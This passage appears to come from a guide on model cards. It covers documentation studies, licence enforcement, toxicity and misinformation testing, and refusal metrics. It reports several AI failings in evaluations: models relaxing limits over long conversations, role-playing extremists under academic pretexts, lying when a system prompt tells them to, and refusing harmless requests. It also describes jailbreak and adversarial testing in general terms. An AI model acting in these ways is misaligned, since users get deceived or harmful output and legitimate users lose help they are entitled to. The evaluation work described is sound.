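The developer would then list the other uses separately. Polish letters are untested, and so is sending emails without review. The model reads handwriting badly, with errors in 18 of 50 scanned letters. The developer forbids using it to reject job applicants. People may try to write scam emails with it, and it refused 460 of 500 such requests in a test. A clinic with Polish letters can see that its use differs from the scenario only in language, so it knows what to test. If the clinic uses the model without that test, it is going beyond the model's stated purpose, which is a common source of model risk.

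### The study of 500 model cards

Chae and colleagues studied the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a model card, 425 (85%) had an explicit licence and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields. Only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy.

The last figure leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has a usage policy for them but doesn't mention it in the cards or licences. Counting them would nearly double the figure, to about 40%. The lower figure seems fairer, though, because a downstream developer who relied on the card wouldn't find the policy.

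To see which risks the cards covered, Chae and colleagues searched them for words from twelve risk categories in guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Information security came up most often, in 288 models, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in 256 and harmful bias in 183. The two highest counts are probably inflated because both word lists include "capabilities", so a card that praised a model's "coding capabilities" would count as covering both risks. The figure for safety-specific fields seems to come from the same search and may also be too high.

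Chae and colleagues found that popular models were not better documented. Downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related keywords (R² below 0.01). Documentation varied more by developer. Meta's and Google's cards used more of the keywords than Qwen's, and when the researchers grouped cards by the similarity of their text, several developers formed distinct clusters. They conclude that user demand isn't driving better documentation.

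This measure is rough because it reflects how much developers write about risks, not how well. The sample contains only popular models, so it can't show whether obscure ones are worse. But the results suggest that downstream developers shouldn't take a high download count as a sign of a thorough card.

Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that includes more specific evidence. Besides the model's origins, the developer records how the model behaved when testers made a harmful request directly, reworded it, framed it as role-play, built up to it over several turns, or used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). A sample entry is "Refuses 95% of direct requests". The developer adds the number of test cases, the type of grader and the date. The card also records how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards, which matters for open-weight models because anyone can retrain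 them. People who modify the model are supposed to test it again and update the card.

Much of the rest is tick boxes, such as one for whether the model resists role-play jailbreaks. A tick is hardly more useful than the vague warnings that Chae and colleagues criticise, because the reader doesn't learn how often the model resisted or what the testers tried. Developers who adopt the card should add a rate next to each tick.

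### Why a prohibition may not bind

A developer may be unable to enforce even a clear prohibition, and one reason is the licence. Of the 500 models, 61.4% had permissive open-source licences, mostly Apache 2.0 or MIT, which give everyone broad rights to use, change and redistribute the model. The Open Source Initiative, which approves such licences, doesn't allow them to exclude particular fields of work, such as military use. Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and forbids some uses in a separate policy. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence will often override such a policy.

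Contract law is another obstacle. An open-source licence gives permission, so it works even if the user never agrees to it, but a policy that restricts the user needs the user's agreement or something courts treat as equivalent. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Chae and colleagues cite *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), in which an appeals court refused to hold a bookseller's customer to such terms. If a card doesn't mention the policy, the developer will struggle to show that users had notice of it.

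Developers are in a stronger position if users have to accept the rules first. When Anthropic released Claude 3, it required all users to read and acknowledge its policy before using its models. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* make the prohibited-use policy part of the agreement. But Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 and doesn't mention that policy in the model's card. The card dates from April 2026, according to Google DeepMind's index *Model cards*, so the study's count of models with a policy predates this change.

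Copyright law may weaken even a custom licence. Open-source licences rest on copyright, which requires a human author. Chae and colleagues think courts are less likely to extend copyright to model weights than to ordinary source code, but there is no settled precedent. If copyright doesn't protect weights, a developer would have to rely mainly on contract, and someone who got a copy from a third party may never have agreed to a contract.

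Monitoring is much easier for a company that runs the model on its own computers. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automatic classifiers that look for breaches of Amazon's acceptable use policy when customers run these models on its service. If someone downloads a model's weights and runs them privately, the developer can't see the requests or answers, and has no account to suspend if it learns of a breach.

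Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence that would include the acceptable use policy and let the developer end the licence after a serious breach. Anyone who distributed a modified version would have to state in its card that they had changed the model. This would remove the conflict between licence and policy, but it wouldn't help developers discover breaches. Ignoring a policy that seems unenforceable is still risky for downstream developers, because a court might enforce it. All five major policies that Chae and colleagues compare also forbid breaking the law, so some of the banned uses would be illegal even without the policies.

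### Cost, self-reporting and enforcement

Chae and colleagues expect critics to object that fuller disclosure is costly and may not work. Nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform people, and they can crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues reply that this evidence mostly concerns consumers, whereas model cards are for people with more technical skill. They add that weak voluntary documentation could lead to stricter regulation. They also accept that a card shouldn't overwhelm its readers, but their template has nine numbered sections and makes only the benchmarks optional. A small developer might reasonably start by listing known failures and untested uses.

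Self-reporting is a harder problem, because developers can leave out whatever makes them look bad. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that selective disclosure is more difficult when the card, the policy and the licence have to agree. This requirement is a weak check if the same company writes all three. Their other suggestions of third-party audits, verification by the platform hosting the model, and community-run benchmarks are more convincing.

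Chae and colleagues concede that breaches are difficult to detect and that lawsuits across borders are slow and expensive. They would rely partly on measures outside the courts. Platforms could make people acknowledge the safety information before downloading a model, give users a way to report misuse, make well-documented models more visible and remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. Removal would stop new downloads from that platform, but people could still use existing copies. There is also no good evidence yet that better cards, policies and licences reduce misuse. Chae and colleagues suggest comparing misuse rates between models with more and less detailed documentation, but they warn that it would be hard to show that the documentation caused any difference.

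## Testing for toxic output

The 2019 proposal also included a sample card for the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a free online service that scores comments. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, developed the classifier in 2017 to predict whether people would find a comment toxic. In the card, Mitchell and colleagues defined a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The intended uses included helping human moderators, giving feedback to commenters and letting readers control what they see. Mitchell and colleagues listed fully automated moderation and judgements about particular people as out of scope.

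The card gave test results for two versions of the classifier. The testers put words such as "gay" into toxic and harmless template sentences to see whether the classifier could tell the two apart equally well for every group. Version 1 did badly on "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual". Real comments that mention such groups are often abusive, so a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) recounts that even "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's early tests. Jigsaw worked on the problem, and version 5 performed more evenly. But Mitchell and colleagues warned that the templates covered only a small set of very specific comments, so version 5 could still fail on ordinary ones.

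### The standard test

Researchers soon began using Perspective to check whether language models write abuse. Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models. In the standard test, the tester chooses prompts, samples several answers to each, scores every answer with a grader and summarises the scores. The tester needs several answers because a language model generates text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce ten harmless answers and then an abusive one.

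*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020) took about 100,000 English sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, with equal numbers from four bands of Perspective's scale, from harmless to very toxic. It cut each sentence in half. Each model wrote 25 continuations of the first half, each up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scored each continuation from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

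They summarised the scores in two ways. To calculate expected maximum toxicity, the tester takes the worst score among the k answers to each prompt, then averages these worst scores over all the prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic answer among the k. Here is a tiny example with two prompts and three answers to each:

| Prompt | Scores | Worst score | At least one toxic answer? |
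|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2 | No |

The expected maximum toxicity is 0.4 and the toxicity probability is 50%, although only one answer in six was toxic.

Gehman and colleagues tested GPT-3 as it came from pretraining. Its expected maximum toxicity was 0.52 with harmless prompts and 0.75 with toxic ones, and its toxicity probability rose from 50% to 87%. These results are a poor guide to current assistants, whose developers train them to avoid abusive output.

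*Aya Model* (2024) points out that both measures rise with the number of answers per prompt. If each answer has a 1% chance of being toxic, independently of the others, the chance of at least one toxic answer in 25 is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. With 100 answers, it is 63%. A toxicity probability therefore means little unless the card gives the number of answers per prompt.

Toxicity probability also depends on how the toxic answers are spread across prompts. Suppose a model always gives abusive answers to 1% of prompts and never to the rest. Its toxicity probability is 1% however many answers the tester samples, although it produces as many toxic answers as the model with a 22% result. A card should therefore also give the overall share of answers that are toxic, which is the most useful figure for someone running a chatbot that shows each user one answer.

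Length can distort the results too. *GLM-130B* (2022) scored only the first complete sentence of each continuation, because Perspective's scores seemed to rise with sentence length. Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters, so it misses abuse at the end of a long answer. Researchers don't always define toxicity probability the same way. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the average score, which would be 22% in the example above instead of 50%.

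### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgement and agreed with it on 88% of a sample of human-written texts, but on only 80% of 100 passages by GPT-2. An agreement rate combines missed toxic text with false alarms, so it isn't enough to correct a test result. The tester also needs people to label a set of answers, then measures the share of toxic answers that the grader flags (the detection rate) and the share of harmless answers that it flags (the false positive rate).

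The flagged answers are a mixture of correct and false flags:

flagged rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. Suppose a grader flags 1.2% of a model's answers, with a false positive rate of 0.8% and a detection rate of 85%. The true rate of toxic answers is (0.012 − 0.008) / (0.85 − 0.008), or about 0.5%. Out of 10,000 answers, about 48 are toxic, and the grader catches about 40 of them. It flags 120 answers in total, so about 80 of its flags are false, because nearly all the answers are harmless and even a low false positive rate applied to that many produces a lot of false flags.

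This correction depends on an accurate estimate of the false positive rate. If that rate were 1.0% instead of 0.8%, the true rate of toxic output would be half as high, and at 1.2%, false alarms would account for every flag. A sample of 1,000 harmless answers is too small to estimate the false positive rate this precisely, because a grader with a rate of 0.8% could easily flag from 3 to 14 of them by chance.

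Correction can also change a comparison between models. If the same grader flags 1.0% of a second model's answers, the second model looks only slightly better than the first, but its corrected rate is half the first model's. This assumes that the grader is equally accurate on both models' answers, which may be wrong if the answers differ in style.

Real graders can be much less accurate than the one in this example. *Why So Toxic?* (2022) compared Perspective's labels for chatbot replies with the majority vote of three researchers. Only 53% of the replies that Perspective flagged were toxic, and it flagged 64% of the toxic ones. The researchers still considered it accurate enough for their study. That is defensible for estimating how many replies are toxic, since the missed replies partly cancel out the false alarms, but such a grader's label for a single reply is too unreliable to depend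 on.

### How recent cards test harmful content

Anthropic and OpenAI now mainly test whether their models comply with requests that break the company's rules. Besides toxicity, these tests cover topics such as drugs, weapons and self-harm, so the overall score isn't a toxicity rate. Separate results on hate, harassment and extremism are more useful to readers worried about abuse.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Russian. The model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of them without a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message). With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, claude.ai, the figure was 99.53%. The failure rate was therefore about eleven times as high without the system prompt. Developers who access the model directly should plan for the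 higher failure rate unless they write and test their own safety instructions.

Anthropic deliberately grades these responses strictly. Fable 5.1 scored almost two percentage points below the earlier Opus 5, mostly because of requests about illegal drugs. It tended to refuse these requests but then add practical details about reducing harm. Many of these responses discouraged drug use, but Anthropic still counted them as failures. A lower overall score may therefore be unrelated to abuse. The 2025 card for Opus 4.1 reports a score of 98.76%, but Anthropic has since updated the test, so this doesn't show that the older model was safer.

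Long conversations are harder for models than single requests. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, another Claude model plays a user whose persona, aims and tactics come from the company's policy experts. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation. On child safety, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single requests but passed only 84% of the conversations. When given the claude.ai instructions, it passed every conversation. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist if the user presented this as an academic or historical exercise.

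OpenAI builds its main test from real conversations that its existing models handled poorly. In the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports the share of responses that didn't break its policies, which was 82.2% for harassment, 86.8% for hate and 92.5% for extremism. GPT-5.4 had scored 79.0%, 94.3% and 100%. OpenAI chose the examples for their difficulty, so GPT-5.5's failure rate of about 18% on harassment doesn't apply to ordinary conversations. The new model did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on harassment but worse on hate and extremism, which an average could have hidden. In its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI merged the hate and harassment tests because they overlapped, so readers of that card can't compare the two categories.

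OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports two kinds of adversarial test. The first uses a fixed set of prompts that AI models wrote to get around the refusals of earlier GPT models, which partly explains those models' low scores on it. The prompts cover biology, violence and cybersecurity, so they aren't much help to someone worried about hateful replies. In the second test, the attacker reads each reply and changes tactics, and the tested model succeeds only if it resists every attempt. By the same arithmetic as for toxicity probability, a model that resists 99% of independent attempts would fail 22% of the time against an attacker with 25 attempts.

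### Wrongful refusals

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests. Developers therefore also test the model on harmless requests about sensitive subjects and count how many it wrongly refuses. For toxicity, these could include explaining what a slur means, sorting abusive comments for a moderator or translating a threatening letter for the police.

Fable 5.1 refused none of Anthropic's harmless requests without a system prompt and 0.34% of them with the claude.ai system prompt. The instructions that prevented most of the harmful responses apparently also caused a few wrongful refusals. A card should therefore report the rates of harmful responses and wrongful refusals for the same set-up, or a developer could pick the better figure from each set-up.

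A low rate can also mean the test was easy. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone asking how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person could be planning a display, doing a school project or building explosives. Whoever writes the test has to decide whether such requests count as harmless, and leaving them out will usually make the model look better. OpenAI now trains its models to help as far as they safely can, instead of simply answering or refusing. Counting refusals would miss answers that are too cautious to be useful, so OpenAI also checks for excessive or judgmental caveats.

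Users may get different responses than the testers did, because Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without the extra safeguards it applies in production. When it released the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic said that such safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests, and that a less capable model answered when they did.

A model's refusals can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests with the same biology prompts, in which one Anthropic model's score for answering the benign prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026. Refusals of requests about abuse could change in the same way, so a card should give the test date. Readers can also look for newer results from outside testers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that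 measures how well models refuse harmful requests, including adversarial ones, while still answering harmless ones.

### Culture, dialect and language

Perspective's public definition says a toxic comment is both rude and likely to drive people away. But Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, so toxicity evidently keeps some readers engaged. Jigsaw also applied the definition inconsistently, since the people who labelled the training data could mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition.

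People also disagree about what is rude. Swearing that would be hostile in an office may be friendly among teenagers, and labellers' backgrounds and beliefs affect how they judge borderline cases. A card should therefore state whose standards the test used and who did the labelling.

Graders often wrongly flag dialect as abusive. Perspective flags too much African American English, as well as slurs that members of a group have reclaimed. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 0.8% of harmless answers in standard English and 4% in a dialect. A model that never wrote anything abusive would look five times as toxic in the dialect as in standard English. If the developer then trained the model to lower its score, the model might learn to avoid the dialect. Some developers, including Google, have also used Perspective to filter training data. If they grade the finished model with Perspective too, the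 test can't detect what the filter wrongly removed.

Differences between languages can be even larger. Perspective scored an insult 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English, so a model could use it in Hindi without the test recording any toxicity. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found the opposite problem with German text, which Perspective rated as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It also describes earlier research in which adding well-known antisemitic codes to a message substantially lowered its score. Before comparing a model's toxicity across languages, a tester should use labels from native speakers to measure the grader's error rates in each language.

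### When the grader changes or closes

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without publishing a list of changes or letting users stay on an earlier version. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on the toxicity test of a widely used benchmark. *Whispering Experts* (2024) used another classifier because Perspective could change without notice.

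Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026 and won't directly help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The company gives lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason for the closure. After that date, nobody will be able to check an old Perspective score by running the test again. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to compare a new grader with Perspective, but not to score new answers.

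No single tool has replaced it. Hartmann and colleagues discuss these alternatives:

| Grader | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Open-source, so testers can keep a fixed copy | Learned from Jigsaw's data; covers 7 languages, against Perspective's 18; treats swearing as toxic whatever the intent |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free; scores 13 categories | OpenAI can change the model behind the same name |
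| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Open weights; testers can write their own definition | Results depend on how testers word the definition, and they may not record it carefully |

Some researchers conclude that no available toxicity classifier is both reproducible and based on a clear definition of what it measures. For new tests, they recommend human labels where possible, or open-weight classifiers with clear version numbers. Anyone who uses a general language model as the grader should publish its settings and instructions. People will still need to label a sample of the answers, because a newer grader can also mistake dialect for abuse.

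### What the card should record

The table below shows the fields a card needs for this test, with entries for an imaginary chatbot on a US gaming forum. The test uses the error rates from the worked example.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | Insults, threats and hateful remarks, by the standards of the forum's adult users. Friendly swearing doesn't count. |
| Model and set-up | Version 2.1 with its usual system prompt and no extra filters; 3–7 November 2026 |
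| Prompts | 2,000 questions from the forum, all in English |
| Sampling | 25 answers per prompt, each up to 200 words, at the default randomness setting |
| Grader | An open-weight classifier, named here with its version; cut-off 0.5 |
| Grader error | Three moderators labelled 5,000 harmless and 400 toxic answers, some from other models. The grader flagged 40 of the harmless ones (0.8%) and 340 of the toxic ones (85%). It also flagged 20 of another 500 harmless answers in African American English (4%). |
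| Toxicity results | 600 of 50,000 answers flagged (1.2%), or about 0.5% after correction. Before correction, toxicity probability was 9% and expected maximum toxicity was 0.15. |
| Requests for abuse | The model produced no abuse in response to 485 of 500 direct requests (97%) and 440 of 500 adversarial prompts (88%), or in 42 of 50 long conversations (84%). |
| Wrongful refusals | 12 of 800 harmless requests (1.5%), mostly questions about slurs |
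| Gaps | No tests in other languages or with children |

A school considering this chatbot would see that friendly swearing didn't count as toxic and that nobody had tested the model with children. It could ask the developer to score the 50,000 answers again under a stricter definition, if the developer had kept them. The school would still need new tests with the kinds of questions its pupils ask.

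## Testing for misinformation

A polite answer can still be false. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone intends to deceive, and people call it disinformation when someone does. Models produce it in several ways with different causes, so each needs its own test. Suppose people use a chatbot to ask about a local election:

| Failure | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a fact | The chatbot makes up the date of the last recount | Short factual questions with known answers |
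| Repeating a common falsehood | It agrees that thousands of dead people voted | Questions about false claims that are spreading |
| Misusing a source | It gives a turnout figure and links to an article with a different one | Journalists compare answers with their sources |
| Writing a falsehood on request | It writes a fake news story saying that polling stations closed early | Requests for disinformation |

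### Inventing facts

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024 to test how well models recall facts. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes its 4,326 short questions on subjects such as history, science, art and television. Each question has a single answer that shouldn't change over time, according to *HalluLens* (2025). Answers are therefore easy to grade. Another AI model compares each one with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

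The designers wanted questions that leading models found hard, so the error rate is much higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 got 46% of the questions right and 49% wrong, so it apparently declined only about 5%.

Some of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong too. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) offers a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, which models answer without search or other tools. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes another successor, with 2,104 questions based on what users want to know. Half are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

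The SimpleQA paper leaves open whether good results on short answers carry over to long ones. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with eight claims has a 34% chance of containing an error, and one with twenty claims has a 64% chance. A model card should therefore state whether its error rate is per claim or per answer. OpenAI reported both when it tested GPT-5 on ChatGPT traffic with browsing on. For the reasoning version, 4.5% of claims were incorrect, and 4.8% of responses had at least one major incorrect claim.

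### When a model declines to answer

Here are the results of two imaginary models on the same 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 540 |
| Wrong | 250 | 60 |
| Declined | 50 | 400 |
| Accuracy (right answers as a share of all questions) | 70% | 54% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 25% | 6% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempted answers | 26% | 10% |
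| Net score (right minus wrong) | 450 | 480 |

Accuracy matters most to someone who checks every answer anyway, such as a librarian looking for leads, who would prefer A because it gives 160 more right answers. A patient reading about a medicine probably won't check, and so needs to know how often the model's answers are wrong. B is the better choice for the patient, because 10% of its answers are wrong, compared with 26% of A's. A company running a help desk also needs the totals per 1,000 questions. With B, it would have to deal with 60 wrong answers and pass 400 questions to staff, compared with 250 and 50 for A.

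Another way to choose between A and B is to decide how heavily to penalize a wrong answer. A attempts 350 more questions than B, and gets 160 more right and 190 more wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, A scores higher only when 190c is less than 160, or c is below about 0.84. For questions about drug doses, c would be far higher, so B would be the better choice.

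B's error rate may be lower because it declined the hardest questions, rather than because it has learned more facts, and A might do just as well if it declined as many. Evaluators could compare the models more fairly by having both state their confidence in each answer, then measuring the error rate on each model's 600 most confident answers.

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of a post by OpenAI, explains that scoring accuracy alone rewards guessing, because a model that guesses will sometimes be right, while one that declines gets no points. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. Training a model to do well on a test with no penalty is therefore likely to produce a model that guesses.

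Real models can differ as much as A and B. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each answered 38.8% of the questions acceptably. But Llama gave false answers to 30% and Gemma to 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4% of the questions in the same test, often enough that it would be frustrating to use for that kind of question.

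Testers also have to decide how to score a task when a safeguard blocks the model and another model answers instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis counted the other model's answers. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included such answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. Publishing both is the better practice, since some customers will use the fallback model and others won't.

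### Repeating false claims

Researchers used to test for common falsehoods with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions from 2021 about popular misconceptions. Larger models tended to do worse at the time because they had learned the misconceptions from human writing. But the questions and answers have been public for five years, so a model may have seen them in training, and a high score no longer shows that it would reject a new falsehood. The questions also don't cover rumours that began after 2021. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) still used 100 of them, but only to test whether models would decline to answer when they had no evidence.

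NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots on newer claims. For its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten provably false claims that are spreading online and write three prompts about each. One is a neutral question, one assumes that the claim is true, and one imitates a "malign actor" who wants the chatbot to produce misinformation. Analysts then grade each of the 30 responses as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. A response that repeats the claim counts as misinformation even if it also advises caution.

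NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, non-responses fell from 31% to 0%, so the share of responses that debunked the claims must have risen from 51% to 65%. The chatbots gave more correct answers and more false ones, so whether they improved depends on how harmful a false answer is. NewsGuard's headline, that the rate of false information had nearly doubled, was accurate but omitted the rise in debunks.

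NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate at more than 28% across 11 chatbots in January 2026. This may be a real improvement, but the results also depend on which ten claims the analysts choose. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that the combined rate of misinformation and non-responses dropped from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July, and chatbots are unlikely to have improved that much in a month. Results for single chatbots are even less certain. Euronews (2025) gives August 2025 figures of 10% for Claude and 17% for Gemini. With 30 prompts per chatbot, that is three false responses for Claude and five for Gemini, and a single claim could account for the difference.

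A more recent test had better results. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Half of the questions were neutral and half assumed that the story was true. In July 2026, six popular chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For example, all six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The test didn't include requests to write propaganda, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of NewsGuard's monitor.

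### Citing and summarising sources

An answer can be true and still misrepresent its source. The best-known test for this is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC and other members. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages, and professional journalists reviewed the answers.

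*AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, from the broadcasting trade association AIB, reports that journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the assistants' answers. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, but EBU (2025) attributes this largely to poor sourcing, so 76% is not the share of its answers that were false.

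A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC separates invented links from other faults, such as crediting the wrong outlet for a syndicated story. The distinction is useful for a downstream developer because a program can check whether a link works, but someone has to read the article to find out whether it supports the claim.

The study is more than a year old, and developers have since replaced the models. Broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for audiences, which gives them a reason to be strict. But other researchers have found similar faults. NPR cites a recent paper from Washington University in St. Louis, which found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI search summaries. Most of these claims had no citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

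### Writing falsehoods on request

NewsGuard's "malign actor" prompts test whether a chatbot will help someone who wants to deceive people. Some include instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends these prompts by pointing to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024, many written by AI, to spread 207 false claims.

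NewsGuard's scoring works less well for requests to write propaganda than for questions. A chatbot that answers such a request with "I can't help with that" has done the right thing, but under NewsGuard's definitions this seems to be a non-response, which counts as a failure in the broader of its two failure rates. The overall averages also combine all three kinds of prompt, so readers can't tell from them how often chatbots wrote propaganda.

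A model card should report results for misinformation requests separately. A tester could ask for 200 fake news stories, social media posts and "leaked" documents based on known false claims, and record how often the model writes something a propagandist could publish. The tester would then repeat the requests in other languages and with excuses, such as research for a novel. The test also needs harmless requests, such as a lesson on spotting fake news or a fact-check that quotes the false claim. An entry might read: "The model refused 180 of 200 direct requests, 150 of 200 requests with an excuse, and, wrongly, 4 of 100 harmless requests."

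Tests also need to include instructions from downstream developers. Anthropic discloses that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. It more often complies when a system prompt instructs it to lie, provided it rates the harm as low. A test that uses only user messages would miss this.

Developers don't necessarily improve these safeguards before important events. The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, tested the election safeguards of AI image tools shortly before the November 2026 midterms and found that only one company had improved them, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

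### Search on and search off

Besides supplying newer facts, web search can correct things the model has learned badly. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that OpenAI measured an average hallucination rate of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and a lower one with browsing on. (A hallucination is a confident statement that the model has made up.)

Search can make models very accurate about the news. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots in February 2026. Each day for two weeks, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports in six regional services, 2,100 in total. The best chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6% correctly. In a parallel test without answer options, accuracy was 16 to 17% lower.

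More than 70% of the errors happened because the chatbots found the wrong material or none. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always gave the right answer. When asked about India's share of the world's merchant sailors, one chatbot missed a BBC Hindi article that gave the figure as 7%. It found an English-language site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. Average accuracy was 79.3% for Hindi, compared with about 89–91% for the other services.

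*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that adding false details to questions reduced accuracy among the four leading models tested from 88–96% to 19–70%. The most vulnerable model accepted the false details 64% of the time. People often misremember the news, so a developer who tests only questions without false details will overestimate how well a chatbot answers real users' questions.

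Bad sources are another risk. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the rise in false answers to chatbots searching the web and treating unreliable sites, including some planted by Russian operations, as credible. The comparison can't isolate the effect of search, because developers changed much else about their chatbots that year. But NPR found in 2026 that state-aligned sources appeared more often in responses where Claude failed to debunk a story than in those where it succeeded, which is consistent with NewsGuard's explanation.

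Researchers disagree about how much of this is deliberate manipulation of chatbots. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) argues that chatbots cite Kremlin-linked sites mainly when there is little reliable coverage to find. The study tried 13 prompts on four chatbots. Only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to such sites, according to a summary by UTS (2025). The test was small, but if the explanation is right, blocking known propaganda sites won't be enough, because the model will still lack a good source. Publishing a correction doesn't always solve the problem either. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after it had written about the claims.

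A card should therefore report results with search on and off, and separate the kinds of question. An imaginary developer might report these results, with 500 questions in each row:

| Questions about | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that don't change | 60 wrong, 140 declined | 30 wrong, 10 declined |
| Events in the past week | 20 wrong, 470 declined | 45 wrong, 15 declined |
| False claims spreading this month | 25 repeated, 350 declined | 90 repeated, 5 declined |

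With search on, the model gives half as many wrong answers about stable facts and becomes useful for news, but it repeats more than three times as many false claims. A school that wants help with history homework would probably turn search on. A health charity worried about the latest vaccine rumour might restrict the search to sites it trusts, then test again.

The card should also give the date of the test, the country where the testers ran it and the search tool. A list of publishers the tool can't reach also helps. In the Stanford study, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses and Claude never did, probably in part because the BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site.

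### What three cards from 2026 disclose

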